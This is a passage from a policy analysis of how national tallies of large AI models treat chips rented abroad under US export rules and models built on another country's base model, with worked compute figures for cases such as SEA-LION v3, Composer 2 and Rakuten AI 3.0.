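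Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a US licence to sell Merbau the chips because Merbau's parent company is in Hangzhou. If Merbau rented them from a Singaporean data center company instead, Merbau's involvement would generally not have required the supplier to get a licence in October 2026. It would now, because 8,000 H100s are more than ten times the threshold for remote access. New chips for the site would also need a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

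| Law | Does it apply to Merbau's run? | Deciding fact | Closest statistical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for chip buyers | Yes, if Merbau buys the chips | Parent in China | Ultimate-parent rule |
| US licence for remote access | Yes, if Merbau rents them | Parent in China and amount of computing power | Ultimate-parent rule |
| US licence for five countries | Yes, for new chips | Delivery to Malaysia, with no US company to claim the exemption | Location rule |
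| EU AI Act | Only if Merbau offers the model in the EU | Market | None |
| China's proposed controls | Probably, if the technology came from Hangzhou | Origin of the technology | Base model |

If the data center operator were American, only part of this result would change. The supplier might be exempt from the licence for Malaysia if it filed the monthly reports, but it would still need a licence for remote access because Merbau would still be the user.

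Selling Merbau to investors in Singapore would change more, because it would no longer have a Chinese parent. Neither US ownership test would then apply, even if the same engineers trained the same model on the same chips. A government might suspect that the sale was a sham, but a statistician using the ultimate-parent rule would reclassify the run as Singaporean.

Singapore and Malaysia have their own interests in the case. Singapore is reviewing the new US rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said the country welcomes data center investment but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", Tang reported. Both governments' recent investigations concern servers that may have been sent on to other countries. Merbau's chips stay in Johor, so its case would not raise that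 concern if the shipping declarations were accurate.

The two governments also have a reason to cooperate with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia could therefore face these measures over a run whose only link to the country is its location.

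### Could the legal reports improve national statistics?

Licence applications could fill the largest gap in the evidence on offshore training, because they must link a user's parent company to a data center and an amount of computing power. Those that arrive by 17 February 2027 may be the most useful. If most data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold apply by then, BIS will have a nearly complete count of this capacity. Outsiders' estimates currently range from 600,000 H100-equivalents to several million.

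The census would still be incomplete. Operators would have no reason to apply if they stop serving Chinese customers before the deadline, fall below the threshold or plan to ignore the rule. The restriction applies to overseas data centers, so applications would not show what Chinese companies rent in the United States. If BIS refused most licences, later applications would provide little information, because the remaining activity would be small, exempt or hidden.

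The other two US sources are narrower. The lists of remote users from January 2026 cover only chips sold under that rule, and they name intended users, who may differ from the actual ones. The monthly reports cover chips for American companies in five countries. They could improve estimates of the American share of capacity in Malaysia or Singapore, but they don't show which customers use it.

None of these records would measure training directly, because TPP measures capacity and not what a customer uses it for.

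Under the EU's AI Act, developers generally have to record a model's training compute and training time, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The required details include energy use but not the location of the data center. The European records show how much compute a model took, and the American records could add where a company has access to chips.

The public will see very little of the information collected under either set of rules, because US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential and EU authorities have to protect trade secrets. But the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Even without compute figures, a complete list would make it easier to count models above 10^25 FLOP by the country where their developer is headquartered, including models whose developers no longer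 publish their training compute. The list would not include Chinese models that nobody offers in the EU.

BIS could publish a yearly table of the computing power it has licensed, broken down by the users' parent country and the data centers' host country, without naming any company. Researchers could then calculate how much of China's known capacity is in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. If companies also had to state how much of that capacity they used for training runs, the same table could give national shares under both the ultimate-parent rule and the location rule. A US Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they are not diverted, according to Tang. That would improve the data on where chips are, but researchers would benefit only if the government published the totals.

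## Who gets the credit when a model is built on another country's model?

In the published counts, the last developer's country gets all the credit, even if most of the compute went into another country's base model. In 2024, the American company Nvidia built three models on one from China's Alibaba. They count as large-scale American models, although Alibaba did at least 98 percent of the training. Under European Union rules, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for a new one only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute.

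### How a developer builds on a foreign model

The developer of a downloadable model publishes all the model's parameters. Another developer can continue training from those parameters instead of starting from random ones, for example by adding text in its own language. It can then release the result under a new name, subject to the original model's licence. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2-72B allows commercial use and changes. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for Llama 3.1.

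A developer that builds on another's model usually needs much less compute than the original developer because the model has already learned language and general knowledge. For example, AI Singapore made SEA-LION v3 70B, released in December 2024, by training Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on another 200 billion tokens, including text in Southeast Asian languages. Meta had trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens. The notes in *Compute-intensive models* imply that the further training took about 76,000 hours of chip time, while Meta reported 7 million hours for the base model. AI Singapore contributed 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1 percent of the total training compute.

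### Whose compute puts a derived model in the count?

When Epoch AI counts models above 10^23 FLOP, it adds a derived model's own training compute to that of its base model. SEA-LION v3 is therefore in the table with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, although AI Singapore's own training used less than the threshold. Epoch AI also records the base model's name and the compute used to fine-tune it in separate fields.

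The extra training can be tiny. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from the same Llama model with about 10^20 FLOP, which took 96 hours on a single chip. The table lists it at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both developers are American, so the credit stays in the same country, but a laboratory anywhere could do the same. Epoch AI limits the number of such entries by preferring the version with the most compute.

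Of the 61 largest models in the table, 12 started from an existing language model. The table gives the compute used for further training for 10 of those, and only two, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Minerva, would pass 10^23 FLOP on that compute alone. Four of the 12 started from another country's model. They are SEA-LION v3 and Nvidia's three NVLM models, which add image understanding to Qwen2-72B.

If the same proportions held for all 453 models in Epoch's September 2025 country table, about 90 would be derived and about 30 would have a foreign base. Those 30 would exceed China's lead of 18, so crediting the base's country could change the ranking. The estimate is rough because it comes from only the largest models of early 2025, and it doesn't show which country would gain.

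Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP leaves out versions of models already on it, so a new version of Llama 3.1-405B doesn't change any country's total on that list. But a similar version of Llama 3.1-70B, which is below that threshold, can add one to the count of large-scale models.

### Recent cases

In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model. Users spotted references to Kimi, the model family of China's Moonshot, and pressed Cursor to explain. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

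Cursor did far more additional training than AI Singapore or Nvidia. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage of training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to good solutions more likely. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that training the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute.

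Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that is a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2, which is built on it, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 1.7 × 10^25. Composer 2.5 has the same base, but Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's share at 85 percent, which would make the total about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

I would not put much weight on the exact totals.

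Cursor has an interest in showing that most of the work was its own, and it doesn't explain how it measured compute. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempted solutions. If Cursor compared chip time, its share of the operations could be smaller than its share of chip time.

If the totals are roughly right, both Composer models are above 10^25 FLOP, but their base model is not. Epoch leaves out versions of a model that is itself above that threshold. This would not exclude the Composer models, so they could add to the American count.

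Cursor's dependence on a Chinese base model may be temporary. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI using ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported that training was under way. That model would count as American even if models were attributed to the country of their base model.

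Japan has a less certain case. In March 2026, Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model, as part of a government-backed programme (Rakuten, 2026). In the model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" but names no base model. The card lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active per token, the same numbers as DeepSeek-V3. KOCPC, a technology site, reported that the configuration file also specifies DeepSeek-V3's design and the same number of layers.

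The matching designs and the wording of the model card make it very likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's parameters. The matching designs alone do not prove this, because a developer can copy a design and train it from scratch. Rakuten has not published its training compute, so its own contribution is unknown.

| Model | Last developer | Base model | Base's compute (FLOP) | Added compute (FLOP) | Added share of total |
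|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLM-D 72B (2024) | United States | Qwen2-72B, China | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| SEA-LION v3 70B (2024) | Singapore | Llama 3.1-70B, United States | 7.9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^22 | 1% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | United States | Kimi K2.5, China | 5.8 × 10^24 | about 1.7 × 10^25 | about 75% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | United States | Kimi K2.5, China | 5.8 × 10^24 | about 3.3 × 10^25 | 85% |
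| Rakuten AI 3.0 (2026) | Japan | Very likely DeepSeek-V3, China | 3.4 × 10^24 | Not published | Unknown |

### Three ways to assign the credit

Suppose a Chinese company trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a Canadian company trains it further with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The derived model's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the two countries split it by compute, each gets:

country's part = compute its developer contributed / total compute of the derived model

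| Rule | Canada | China |
|---|---|---|
| All to the last developer | 1 model, 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0 |
| All to the base's developer | 0 | 1 model, 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Split by compute | 0.04 models, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.96 models, 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

Giving all the credit to the last developer fits the usual argument for the headquarters rule, since the Canadian company decides how its model behaves and who can use it, and the Chinese company can't take back a file that others have downloaded. But doing so greatly overstates Canada's ability to carry out large training runs, because its company has shown only that it can do a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

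Giving all the credit to the base model's developer shows dependence better. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the Canadian company would have to find another base for its next version or train one itself. But this rule gives the last developer no credit, however much work it did. Composer 2.5 would count as a Chinese model, although Cursor reports doing 85 percent of the training.

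Splitting credit by compute handles both cases, but few entries have the necessary data. Epoch AI names a base for 709 of its 3,731 models and gives fine-tuning compute for only 260, so credit could be split for at most 37 percent of the derived models. Identifying the base can also be difficult. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces which models on the download site Hugging Face came from which others, but this doesn't cover Composer 2, which is available only inside Cursor's products.

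Adding up the compute recorded for each model counts the base model's compute again for every model derived from it, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. If ten companies each did the same further training as the Canadian one, the database would record a total of 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the base model and the ten models derived from it. The developers would have used only 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth as much. The simplest solution is to credit each country only with the new operations its developers carried out.

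This has already happened on a small scale with the NVLM models. Their entries add up to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the United States, but Nvidia's further training accounts for only about 1 percent of that. The rest is Alibaba's training of Qwen2-72B, counted three times. Qwen2-72B also has its own entry under China.

### The EU's one-third threshold

When a company modifies a model and offers it in the EU, European regulators similarly need to know whether the company has become the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that follow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This means the modifier has to contribute more than a quarter of the combined compute.

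In the Canadian example, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used 2 × 10^23, so it would not become a provider. Neither would AI Singapore or Nvidia with the 2024 models, but Cursor would become one if its figures are right and it offers Composer in the EU.

The test behind the threshold is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. If the Canadian company's base model had no systemic risk and its training compute were unknown, the company would be far above the limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and would instead become a provider.

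An earlier draft would have covered many more companies. It set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. AI Singapore's further training used 27 times that much compute.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model has duties only for its modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, so the original developer remains responsible for the base model. The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. When a developer trains its own model further, the result is legally still the same model, no matter how much compute the extra training uses.

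Statisticians could borrow the threshold and count a derived model for the last developer's country only if that developer contributed more than a quarter of the compute. Composer 2 would count as a new American model, while SEA-LION v3 and the NVLM models would count as versions of their base models. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a developer that contributed 24 percent would get no credit. It would still be better than the present method, which can count a model as another large-scale model after 96 hours of computing on one chip.

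### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also benefit from a foreign model without using its parameters. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on text that another (the teacher) generates. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, which took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, partly so that others could generate training data with it.

The student's recorded compute covers its own training on this text, but not training the teacher or generating the text. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating a trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as all of the Canadian company's further training. Epoch AI has no field for teachers, and none of the published country counts include the teacher's compute.

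Even with such a field, credit would be hard to divide. One teacher model can be used to train thousands of student models, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the teacher's own training to count toward each. Outsiders also depend on what developers disclose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the finished model contains no record that would let others check this.
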